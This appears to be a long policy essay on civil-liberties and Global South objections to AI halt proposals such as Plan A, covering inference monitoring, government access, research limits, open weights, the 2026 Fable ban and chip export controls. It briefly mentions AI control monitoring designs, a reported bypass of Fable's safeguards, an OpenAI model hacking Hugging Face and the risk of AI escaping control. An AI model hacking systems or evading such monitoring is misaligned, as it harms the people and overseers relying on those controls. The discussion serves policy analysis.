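| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | about 0.1% |
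| None | 100 billion | about 99.9% |

The first share is 100,000 divided by roughly 100.1 billion. If everyone in the world shared the fully protected tier, each H100-equivalent would have to serve about 80,000 people.

These are ceilings, and the last one is far above any amount of computing power that exists today. The fully protected tier would be 0.002% of the American allowance for 2032 alone, which is 5 billion H100-equivalents, and the probabilistic tier would be 2%. These percentages also exaggerate the loss of privacy, because robots and automated research would use far more computing power than conversations would. A small tier could handle a lot of simple chat, but people would have to give up their privacy to use the best models.

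The AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) confirms that last point. It sorts inference by risk:

- AI systems that do AI research would run inside the data centers that develop new models, under special controls.
- AI systems used in dangerous domains, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to log their work.
- Most other uses, including chatbots, medicine and law, could run with zero data retention, but only models behind the frontier could have it in full.

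Guards would carry all logs from dangerous domains, and some records of ordinary use outside the zero-retention tier, to the development data centers, where safety researchers would study them. Researchers would therefore see some people's conversations even if no government abused its access. Models with zero data retention would still have filters that refuse dangerous requests.

Zvi quotes the technologist and author Ramez Naam, who thinks Plan A's proposals violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Naam is sensible to refer to its spirit, because the legal position is less clear. American courts have generally given people little protection for records they hand to a company, although the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location data in 2018. Conversations with an AI can reveal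 more than a location history does, but a court could still treat them as records that users handed to a company.

Zvi replies that free countries already violate the spirit of those amendments much more seriously and for worse reasons. Zvi's examples of heavy government intrusion are Covid restrictions, income-tax reporting and the war on drugs. Zvi also objects to Naam's comparisons with the worst governments of the 20th century. The reply is a fair answer to the charge that Plan A would make a country totalitarian, but a weaker defense of the monitoring itself, since Zvi would like to roll back many of the existing intrusions.

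Alexander makes a similar argument about AI companies. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated telling the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander concludes that the surveillance people fear is already here, and that only something like Plan A, with zero data retention for consumer AI, would end it. He is right that the surveillance already exists, but he overstates what Plan A offers. If 1a3orn's figures are right, full protection would cover a small amount of computing power, and the transparency plan limits that protection to older or weaker models.

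How much inspectors could read also depends on the monitoring equipment. 1a3orn assumes that governments would have access to plaintext (readable text). The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would give the foreign inspector only signed hashes, which are short codes that can show whether a record has been changed without revealing its contents. The data center's operator would keep the readable records and produce only the samples chosen for a check, so the inspector would not need a copy of everyone's conversations. But the operator would have to store the records for as long as a check was possible, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against keeping records, and the operator's own government could demand them.

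MIRI shares the concern, even though it wants a stricter agreement than Plan A. Its *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the loss of personal privacy for the sake of AI governance "one of the worst failure modes". TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are sealed areas of a chip that can prove which code they are running without revealing the data. The article suggests that regulators could prevent misuse by controlling how models run, perhaps without collecting anyone's chats, though how well that would work is a technical question.

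In an online reply to 1a3orn, a co-author of Plan A wrote that the plan would "still work OK" with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention and without its ban on new open-weight models. Allowing more zero-retention inference would answer much of the objection. The reply also suggests that the deal between the United States and China doesn't depend on keeping most people's data, so the plan's small cap on zero-retention inference needs some other justification, such as preventing misuse.

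The second part would do more harm. 1a3orn values open-weight models for privacy because a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and small providers can compete by promising not to monitor their users. Most people would never use these options, but 1a3orn compares them to strong encryption. If enough ordinary people use encryption, using it is no longer suspicious, and everyone can switch to it if they need to. When another commenter warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, a Plan A author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defenses would prevent the worst outcomes.

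The offer came in a discussion thread, in what the author called a quick late-night reply. The objection to reading inference still applies to the published plan until the team changes it.

### What would stop governments from abusing their access

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raises a problem that a larger privacy tier wouldn't solve. The AI Futures Project reproduces his criticism in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). Krier thinks the group worries about companies gaining too much power and underestimates the danger from the state, which he says was behind most of the horrors of the past. Network taps and the power to shut down most training compute would give governments tools for repression. In his view, the verification system is "designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". Krier has an interest in the outcome because Plan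 A would restrict his employer, but that doesn't affect whether he is right about what the system would detect.

The incentives support him, because the two governments would police each other's training but have little reason to police each other's spying at home. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States would be in danger and have strong reason to expose it. If China read its own citizens' conversations with AI, the United States would lose nothing under the agreement, and the same is true in reverse. 1a3orn makes the related point that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make either keep its promise on data retention, so governments could drop that promise and keep the rest of the deal.

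Alexander partly concedes this, writing that a less idealistic government could adopt the measures that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out those that spread it, such as the duty to publish algorithms. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay goes further, arguing that any such plan has a similar version that gives more power to the people running it, and that they would always prefer that version. The commenter sees public pressure as the only remedy short of a complete shutdown, but doubts that pressure would be enough.

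The first of the AI Futures Project's two replies is that governments already have this power. It writes that the American government can see into data centers if it wants to, that the president could take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, and that export controls could block a model's release. Another commenter on 1a3orn's essay disagreed, calling direct access to the hardware "a substantial escalation" for users. Under present law, the commenter wrote, the government can demand recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. It could lie about its reasons, but it would have to lie to a company that might resist, and direct access would remove that obstacle.

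The commenter has the stronger argument. Legal demands for records take time, leave a trail and give a company's lawyers something to contest. Using the Defense Production Act to take over a company is public and politically difficult. An agency that already had a permanent connection to the cables could misuse it quietly. The verification design could restore some of these obstacles by leaving readable records with the operator, but only if the government didn't also control the operator.

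The project's second reply is that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could see what only the American government can see now, including the code that trains the most powerful models. This is a good answer to the fear that a company or president might secretly train AI systems to serve them, but it does little to protect chatbot users from surveillance. Publishing the training code would not show whether an agency had read a particular person's conversations, and letting more governments see private data would leave users with less privacy.

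One of 1a3orn's commenters offered a more promising defense. Under Plan A, companies in several countries would have models of similar ability. The ceiling would keep them from competing much on ability, so they might compete on privacy. European governments would want to use AI for state secrets without spying on one another, and the checks they set up could protect private customers too. 1a3orn doubts that Europe would offer such a service to foreigners or that any of these governments cares enough about privacy to compete on it. Alexander gives another reason for doubt, which is that foreign companies generally comply when the United States tells them to block American users.

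The co-author who answered 1a3orn argues that surveillance would be worse under the alternative, an unrestrained race, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. Much of this argument depends on how fast AI advances. Even if the co-author is right, an agreement could include stronger protections than Plan A has now, such as independent audits of data access and penalties for governments that misuse it. Krier's objection still applies until an agreement gives someone other than the governments involved the power to enforce such rules.

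### Limits on research

Naam also invokes the First Amendment, which applies most clearly here to restrictions on research. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A government could argue that a limit on large training runs regulates industrial activity, but it would have a harder time defending a ban on studying or describing a method.

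The AI Futures Project says American and Chinese regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" research directions, and that anyone could check the evidence because companies would have to publish their work. In its scenario, for example, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and shout until China agrees to a joint ban. Governments everywhere in the scenario generally ban training practices that a majority of countries consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

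1a3orn objects that this is not a procedure, since agreements normally exist to replace contests of strength with rules. 1a3orn mainly worries that countries would refuse to sign, but researchers would suffer too. A researcher whose field was closed after a phone call between presidents would have no rule to cite. Krier quotes an appendix to Plan A that suggests using courts as a "backstop" if a regulator does a bad job, which leaves the courts' role vague. The co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, still thought it had chosen well, and would accept a better design if someone proposed one.

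The transparency plan would also put researchers under close observation. A public database would log everything AI researchers did on the clusters that develop new models, along with any queries from the public. A second database would hold the code, prompts and models' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. Members of the public could buy computing time on these clusters with the same access as company researchers. The plan is meant to let outsiders catch a company that gives its models a hidden agenda, or a regulator that punishes firms it dislikes. That is a reasonable condition for the few companies building the most powerful systems. It would be harder on a student who bought a few hours of computing time, because the public log would include every failed idea.

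Plan A does less to restrict what researchers say to one another, although compulsory publication of algorithms raises separate free-speech questions. MIRI's research bans and interviews with researchers would go much further and cover work that doesn't need a large cluster.

A complete shutdown could be less intrusive for ordinary users. According to the transparency plan, governments could enforce one through declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without digital access to the clusters. The co-author who answered 1a3orn conceded that, of the plans the team had compared, only a shutdown could seriously be called less frightening on surveillance. MIRI's inspectors would still have to check that chips were not training new models, but the heaviest intrusion in its agreement would fall on researchers. The free-speech objection is therefore stronger against MIRI's halt, and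 the objection to reading people's conversations is stronger against Plan A.

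## Digital-rights groups on licenses, compute thresholds and open models

American digital-rights groups argued that code is speech long before Plan A. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used this argument in the 1990s to challenge export controls on encryption software, and it now applies it to AI models. These groups' statements on AI mostly concern measures short of a halt, such as licenses for developers, export controls and limits on publishing model weights. A security-enforced halt would need stricter versions of these measures, so many of the groups' objections would also apply to it.

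### What the groups have said

In 2023 EFF published a list of questions for lawmakers who wanted to regulate generative AI. The group urged them to target harmful uses instead of the tools, and to check whether existing laws on fraud and defamation were enough. It also warned them not to let speculative dangers distract them from documented ones, such as biased decisions about housing and government benefits.

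Most of the other statements date from 2024, when the U.S. Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) replied that the evidence did not yet show that open models materially increased the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It accepted that future models might, and asked the government to develop better tests. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) published a comment in which a coalition of rights groups argued that openness helps outsiders audit AI systems for discrimination.

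Mozilla and CDT organized a letter with nearly 50 signatories, including EFF (Mozilla, 2024). The signatories asked for great caution in regulating the publication of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. They also wanted advice from agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, and "not just the agencies that oversee national security" (quoted on the site of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank).

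The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes comments from two more groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Access Now. In July 2024, NTIA reported too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, as Public Knowledge noted, and recommended monitoring the risks. Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed that conclusion in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*.

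| Group | Date | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | 2023 | Licensing AI models | Against; regulate harmful uses |
| CDT | March 2024 | Open weights | No broad restrictions on current evidence |
| Coalition published by the ACLU | March 2024 | Openness and audits | Openness aids audits; independent audits before deployment |
| Mozilla | March 2024 | Open weights | Great caution before regulating publication |
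| EPIC | 2024 | Open weights | May help independent evaluation and competition; weigh each degree of openness |
| Access Now | 2024 | AI and corporate power | Consider concentration of power and effects on marginalized communities |
| Venzke (ACLU) | September 2024 | Open weights | No bans on release without evidence; prohibit uses whose harms cannot be mitigated |
| EFF | June 2026 | Export controls on AI models | Against the controls; limited, evenhanded rules may be justified |

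The 2024 comments answered a question about model weights, so they don't show whether these groups would support or oppose a halt. EFF addressed the subject more directly in June 2026, when it wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a pause out of fear that AI was becoming too powerful, and said that regulators should be "cutting through the hype". This suggests that EFF distrusts the idea, although it did not examine any plan for a halt.

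CDT discussed the danger that motivates a halt, which is that AI systems could escape human control. It called this risk speculative and said the main arguments for it came from philosophers writing years before today's language models. It added that papers on the subject typically offered no specific factual evidence. This criticism is weaker now that an OpenAI model has hacked Hugging Face. CDT also doubted that an AI could gain control of the physical assets it would need to cause a catastrophe, and the OpenAI incident doesn't settle that question. Even in 2024, CDT thought the possible harm was too great to dismiss the risk out of hand.

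### How a compute threshold works in law

The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate a model's total before training begins, since training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

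A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the model is open-weight, the developer loses an exemption from some paperwork. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model similarly capable. These duties are not a licensing requirement, because the developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

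Critics object that compute measures the amount of work that went into training and is a poor guide to how people will use the resulting model. The coalition comment that the ACLU published lists harms from much simpler software. Tenant-screening programs have confused people with similar names, state Medicaid systems have arbitrarily cut benefits, and a widely used hospital algorithm referred Black patients for care less often than equally ill white patients. Some of these systems are basic statistical models that need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. CDT similarly argues that whether a large model is safe or fair depends on where and how people use it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends aiming rules at uses and effects, and relying on technical proxies sparingly.

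This is a strong argument against using compute as the main test in AI law. It is weaker against a threshold meant only to prevent superintelligence, because supporters of a halt fear the capability itself, however it is first used. Capable open models pose a different problem for their thresholds. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* points out that these models are freely available and keep improving, so AI is not a scarce resource that a government can ration like radio frequencies. MIRI's separate limit on post-training partly addresses this.

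### Licenses and identity checks

EFF's main practical objection to licensing is that large companies can easily meet the requirements, while small competitors and nonprofits may not, and independent open-source developers might have to stop. EFF argues that when the largest companies ask for regulation, lawmakers should consider whether the rules would cement those companies' power. CDT adds that computing costs already push the market for closed models toward concentration, and that a few companies could end up deciding what knowledge and expression AI allows.

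Open models are an imperfect remedy for market concentration. CDT acknowledges that Google used open-source phone and browser software to strengthen its position. The coalition warns in its comment that a large developer can benefit from outsiders' work on its open model and later close it, knowing that few of them can afford to compete. Atkinson (2025) rejects the claim that open-source AI breaks up oligopolies in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*.

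A halt would affect competition differently from a license. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, so they would lose the most from a ban on it. But they would keep their best models, and nobody could train better ones. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would also stop smaller developers from catching up with existing models.

Identity checks also raise a privacy problem. People can rent specialized chips from cloud companies, so a government that wants to know who is training large models needs those companies' help. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, according to Lawfare, would extend export controls to foreigners using controlled American technology remotely. The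 chip rules of the same month, which Alexander describes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also affect open models, because buyers must certify that they will not disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the U.S. government.

Wherever such checks applied, nobody could rent computing power anonymously. A journalist or dissident who could not run a model at home would have to identify themselves to a company that the authorities could question. A rule limited to customers renting thousands of chips would affect few individuals, and many customers already identify themselves when they pay. Checking everyone who sends a question to a model would be far more intrusive. Alexander observes that the public already accepts banks verifying their customers and reporting suspicious transactions. But conversations with an AI can reveal much more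 than a list of purchases, so that acceptance is a poor guide to how far AI checks should go.

### Code as speech and approval before release

EFF argues that the First Amendment protects the publication of software because software carries ideas and technical knowledge. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that forbid expression in advance instead of punishing it afterward, are unconstitutional. EFF compares a regulator with power over access to generative AI to a government that controls printing presses, and worries that the regulator would decide in advance what these tools may express.

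Courts have, however, allowed some restrictions on code. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Model weights may get less protection than source code, since people can't read them for ideas. In an extreme case in 1979, a federal judge imposed a prior restraint, barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A government defending a ban on dangerous model weights could cite the judge's decision, but such an order is of little use once the information is public.

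Some supporters of strong rules still want checks before release. The coalition comment calls for independent audits before anyone deploys a system that affects people's opportunities, and for deployment only if the benefits outweigh the harms. These checks would apply to a particular use of a system, such as screening job applicants, which makes them easier to reconcile with free speech than a permit to publish a model. Atkinson wants open-source models to meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for noncommercial research. AI-ethics groups such as AI Now and AlgorithmWatch also favor strong duties for developers.

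Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed more direct government control. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to four risks and base decisions on third-party assessments. Within days of his essay, the government blocked an Anthropic model without any such process.

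### The June 2026 order and the Fable ban

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary program, developers could give the government early access to these models and help choose the trusted partners who would get access next.

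The order assesses models by what they can do, which avoids one weakness of a compute threshold. But the tests are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency applies them consistently. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval before release. The Internet Governance Project reports that officials had earlier considered rules like those for approving medicines, and that the final order cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

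Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter barring foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. A company that doesn't know every user's nationality has little other way to comply with such a rule. If governments used these rules regularly, AI companies would have a strong reason to check every user's identity, including Americans'.

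Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. CEPA, a policy research center, reported Anthropic's account that the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details. The White House called the controls a last resort. Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

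The legal basis for the Commerce Department's ban on foreigners using Fable was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as exporting it. But Fable's users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Its letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the ban to foreigners from every country. The department could argue that users might train a rival model on Fable's answers, a real practice called distillation. According to the essay, however, existing rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as an export.

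EFF called the export controls haphazard and unnecessary. It argued that other models had similar hacking abilities, yet the government asked their developers only to join a voluntary program. EFF also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and a court had temporarily blocked those sanctions. EFF did not claim to know whether the controls were another punishment or a misguided security measure. It conceded that cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules.

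*On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, makes a similar argument. The group helped draft an open letter on June 14 asking the government to return to a more transparent process, while accepting that states have a right to regulate AI companies. The R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a more general objection in *The Fable Fiasco*, which describes the ban as the mandatory approval system that the June 2 order had disclaimed.

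According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Mythos returned on June 26, but only for selected government organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, a week after a legal technology company had sued. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request weakens the theory that the government only wanted to punish Anthropic, although Anthropic had received a binding order rather than a request.

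The episode is a concrete example of what the civil-liberties objection warns about. Officials used a secret letter to withdraw a model worldwide, under rules written for other purposes and without needing a court's approval first. But the ban stopped people only from using a finished model and didn't stop anyone from training a new one. It was therefore much easier to impose than a halt would be, and it shows little about whether inspectors under a negotiated treaty would behave the same way.

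### Open weights or published algorithms

*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) instead concludes from the Fable ban that Europe needs open models, because foreign governments can cut off access to closed ones. A company with a copy of a model's weights can keep using it regardless of what the US government or the developer decides. Businesses that CDT interviewed also had more ordinary problems with closed models, because frequent changes to the models and their terms of service made it harder to maintain products and honor contracts with clients.

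Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander defends this partly on economic grounds. The newest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may stop giving them away if the cost rises to $10 billion. His safety argument is stronger. The government allowed Fable back only after Anthropic promised additional safeguards, and users could remove such safeguards from an open model. Alexander expected open models to reach the level of Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months.

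CDT argued in 2024 that restricting American open models would achieve little because China and other countries were producing their own. That is a good argument against a ban by the United States alone, but not against Plan A, under which China would also stop releasing open models. CDT also wanted policy to depend on marginal risk, the extra danger an open model creates compared with closed models and existing technology. In 2024 the safeguards on closed models were so easy to defeat that this extra danger seemed small. It will grow if closed models gain reliable protection against misuse, although Anthropic thinks perfect protection is not currently possible.

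Plan A offers its published algorithms instead of open weights, and a share of compute for countries that join the agreement. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. If that happened, no single government or company could easily control what AI was allowed to say. Preventing such control is one of CDT's main reasons for defending open models.

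A hospital or a small business would gain much less from a published algorithm, because it could not afford to train the model. It would have to use a company's servers and trust that company with its data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, told NTIA that open weights help people whose work requires strict privacy, for example in medicine or personal finance. By contrast, Anthropic keeps data from customers of Fable, a closed model, for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Alexander replies that only technically skilled people would run open models anyway, and that they could use a virtual private network to reach foreign services. But a foreign provider can still read what its users send.

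Published algorithms would also not fully replace inspecting the model itself. Outside researchers can test downloaded weights for bias without asking the developer, and CDT notes that AI companies have obstructed independent research on their products. Plan A's public training records could reveal more about how companies built a model than its weights do, but researchers would depend on the new institutions to keep those records open. CDT argues that the government must keep compelled disclosures narrow, so forcing American companies to publish their methods could face a First Amendment challenge.

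Published algorithms are therefore a reasonable substitute for open weights if the aim is competition between large companies, but a poor one if the aim is private use. CDT has pointed to options between full release and none, such as letting researchers test models before publication and holding back models with particularly risky abilities until testing is complete. Plan A could use such tests to keep allowing new open models with abilities below an agreed danger level, instead of ending all new open releases after 2030.

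## The Global South objection to unequal chip access and outside rule-making

When the U.S. government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users around the world lost the model, and their own governments had no part in the decision. Many governments and researchers in Africa, Latin America and Asia were already complaining that their countries cannot get enough AI chips and have little say in the rules that decide who can. A country may have one of these problems without the other. Saudi Arabia can afford a great many chips but doesn't write the American export rules that govern its purchases. A small island state has a full vote in the UN General Assembly but no large data center.

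Most of the evidence comes from disputes over American export controls, since no government has tried to enforce a halt. Those controls exist mainly to keep advanced chips from China, so people who object to them may not oppose stopping superintelligence.

### Where the computing power is

The United States and China host about 86% of the world's data center capacity, according to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, hosts about 1%. The United States has around three quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI. Most African data centers run finished models rather than train new ones. Researchers call the two sides of this divide Compute North and Compute South.

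*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a directory that lists more than 4,400 data centers in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. That count puts Germany ahead of China, which can't be right as a measure of computing power, because one site may hold a hundred thousand chips and another a few racks of servers. Capacity is a better measure, and by that measure Africa is even further behind.

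Private investment in AI is also concentrated. Cai and Guan report that the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83%, of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI worldwide in 2025. China received less than 4%, although that figure leaves out state funding.

Export controls are only part of the reason for these gaps. In May 2026 Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data center because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. Only about 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in rich ones. Even if the U.S. government lifted every control, the poorest countries would still lack the electricity and the money to run many more chips. The controls matter most to countries that could otherwise buy chips in large numbers, such as India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

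New data centers don't always bring independence either. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control close to two thirds of the cloud market. The African company Cassava Technologies has built what it calls an AI factory, but it runs on Nvidia hardware under a partnership with Nvidia, which also owns shares in Cassava. SAIIA's op-ed concludes that the sovereignty of such countries is "rented".

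### The Indian supercomputer dispute

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In 1987 the United States offered the X-MP/14 instead, which had one processor instead of two, on condition that India accept safeguards against military use. India took the smaller machine. The following year its government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers in India, and the center finished its first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

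India could build its own supercomputer, the PARAM, because it could still import the parts, including its processors, called transputers, from the British company Inmos. The case therefore only partly supports the usual moral that denial makes a country self-reliant. MIRI's agreement would prevent a country from building a supercomputer this way, since inspectors would track new chips from the factory and control the equipment for making them.

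The American officials also had reason to worry. India did need to forecast monsoons, but the same computer could have simulated a warhead, and the seller could not know what its owner would run on it five years later. AI chips are just as versatile. A seller who worries about misuse has to refuse, supply less than the buyer wants or monitor use after the sale, and India experienced all three in a single sale.

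### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, as the Biden administration was ending, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same approach worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It sorted countries into three groups, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes in detail.

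| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, most of Africa | Limited by caps and licenses |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran | Already barred |

No country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia was among the close allies. But the middle group also included Portugal and much of Eastern Europe, so the grouping didn't simply separate rich countries from poor ones.

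Each middle-group country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A company could buy about 1,700 a year without a license. Large American cloud providers with trusted status could exceed the national caps, but they could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25% in the whole group. Even trusted companies could not build the largest data centers in much of the world. The rule also let companies export the weights of models trained on the largest clusters only to firms headquartered in the allied countries.

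The national cap did not depend on population, so India would have been allowed one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people and Uruguay one for every 70. Carnegie's analysts thought the cap left room for most countries' commercial needs, because most data centers contained far fewer than 50,000 such chips, but they expected India to reach it quickly. They recommended a higher limit for India and a clearer way for countries to move into the favored group. They wrote that this would weaken the impression that American policy was meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

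Many middle-group countries would therefore not have reached the cap for years. They could still reasonably resent it, because another government had limited an industry they hoped to build and had not said how they could escape the limit.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, just before most of it was due to take effect. BIS did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the current controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An older restriction stayed in force throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever those companies operated.

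### Country-by-country deals and Pax Silica

Before the repeal, Carnegie's analysts warned against replacing the rule with separate deals with each country. The U.S. government could offer chips in exchange for lower tariffs, purchases of American oil or a break with Chinese suppliers, but it had too few officials to negotiate with dozens of countries at once. Officials had already needed months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

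Wealthy Gulf states gained from bargaining with the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of Nvidia's newest chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, up to 35,000 for each. These chips are much more powerful than an H100, so each approval probably exceeded what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-group country over three years. The rule's caps at least treated Senegal and Saudi Arabia alike, while separate deals favor governments that have something the United States wants.

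The following month the United States started Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. The founding signatories were the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon after. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that some raw materials for chips come from Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none of which was a founder.

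Press reports have overstated the size of the Pax Silica coalition. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that 35 countries had joined the American initiative at a June summit. According to the think tank ITIF, those countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which endorsed growth-friendly regulation, while 25 parties had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by August 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the coalition but reports that critics find it unfocused, nonbinding and centered on the United States, with odd omissions such as Canada and Mexico.

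On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it commits them to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure and to enforce their national controls more strongly, and that it proposes five working groups. India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside the United States and five of its close allies, and the signatories call themselves "aligned partners".

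### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On the day of the San Francisco signing, BIS announced a rule that tightened one signatory's access to chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. The rule also restored earlier license requirements for other groups of countries.

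*The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes Pax Silica as the arrangement that already determines who may buy computing power, with membership conditional on political alignment. Singapore's case suggests that alignment is less useful than Schoemaker implies. A year after helping to found the coalition, Singapore still needed American licenses. The American export-control agency decides who gets chips, and it doesn't have to approve sales to coalition members.

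The new licenses are not required for sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Amazon could equip a data center in São Paulo without a license, while a Brazilian competitor would have to apply for one. This strengthens the companies on which these countries already depend, though it may be reasonable if American companies are easier to supervise. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving no reason to group Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs. According to the newsletter, the most likely reason is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém for TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app.

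The other main part of the rule covers remote access. Chinese companies could get around existing restrictions by renting American chips in other countries' data centers, and according to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent this. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country.

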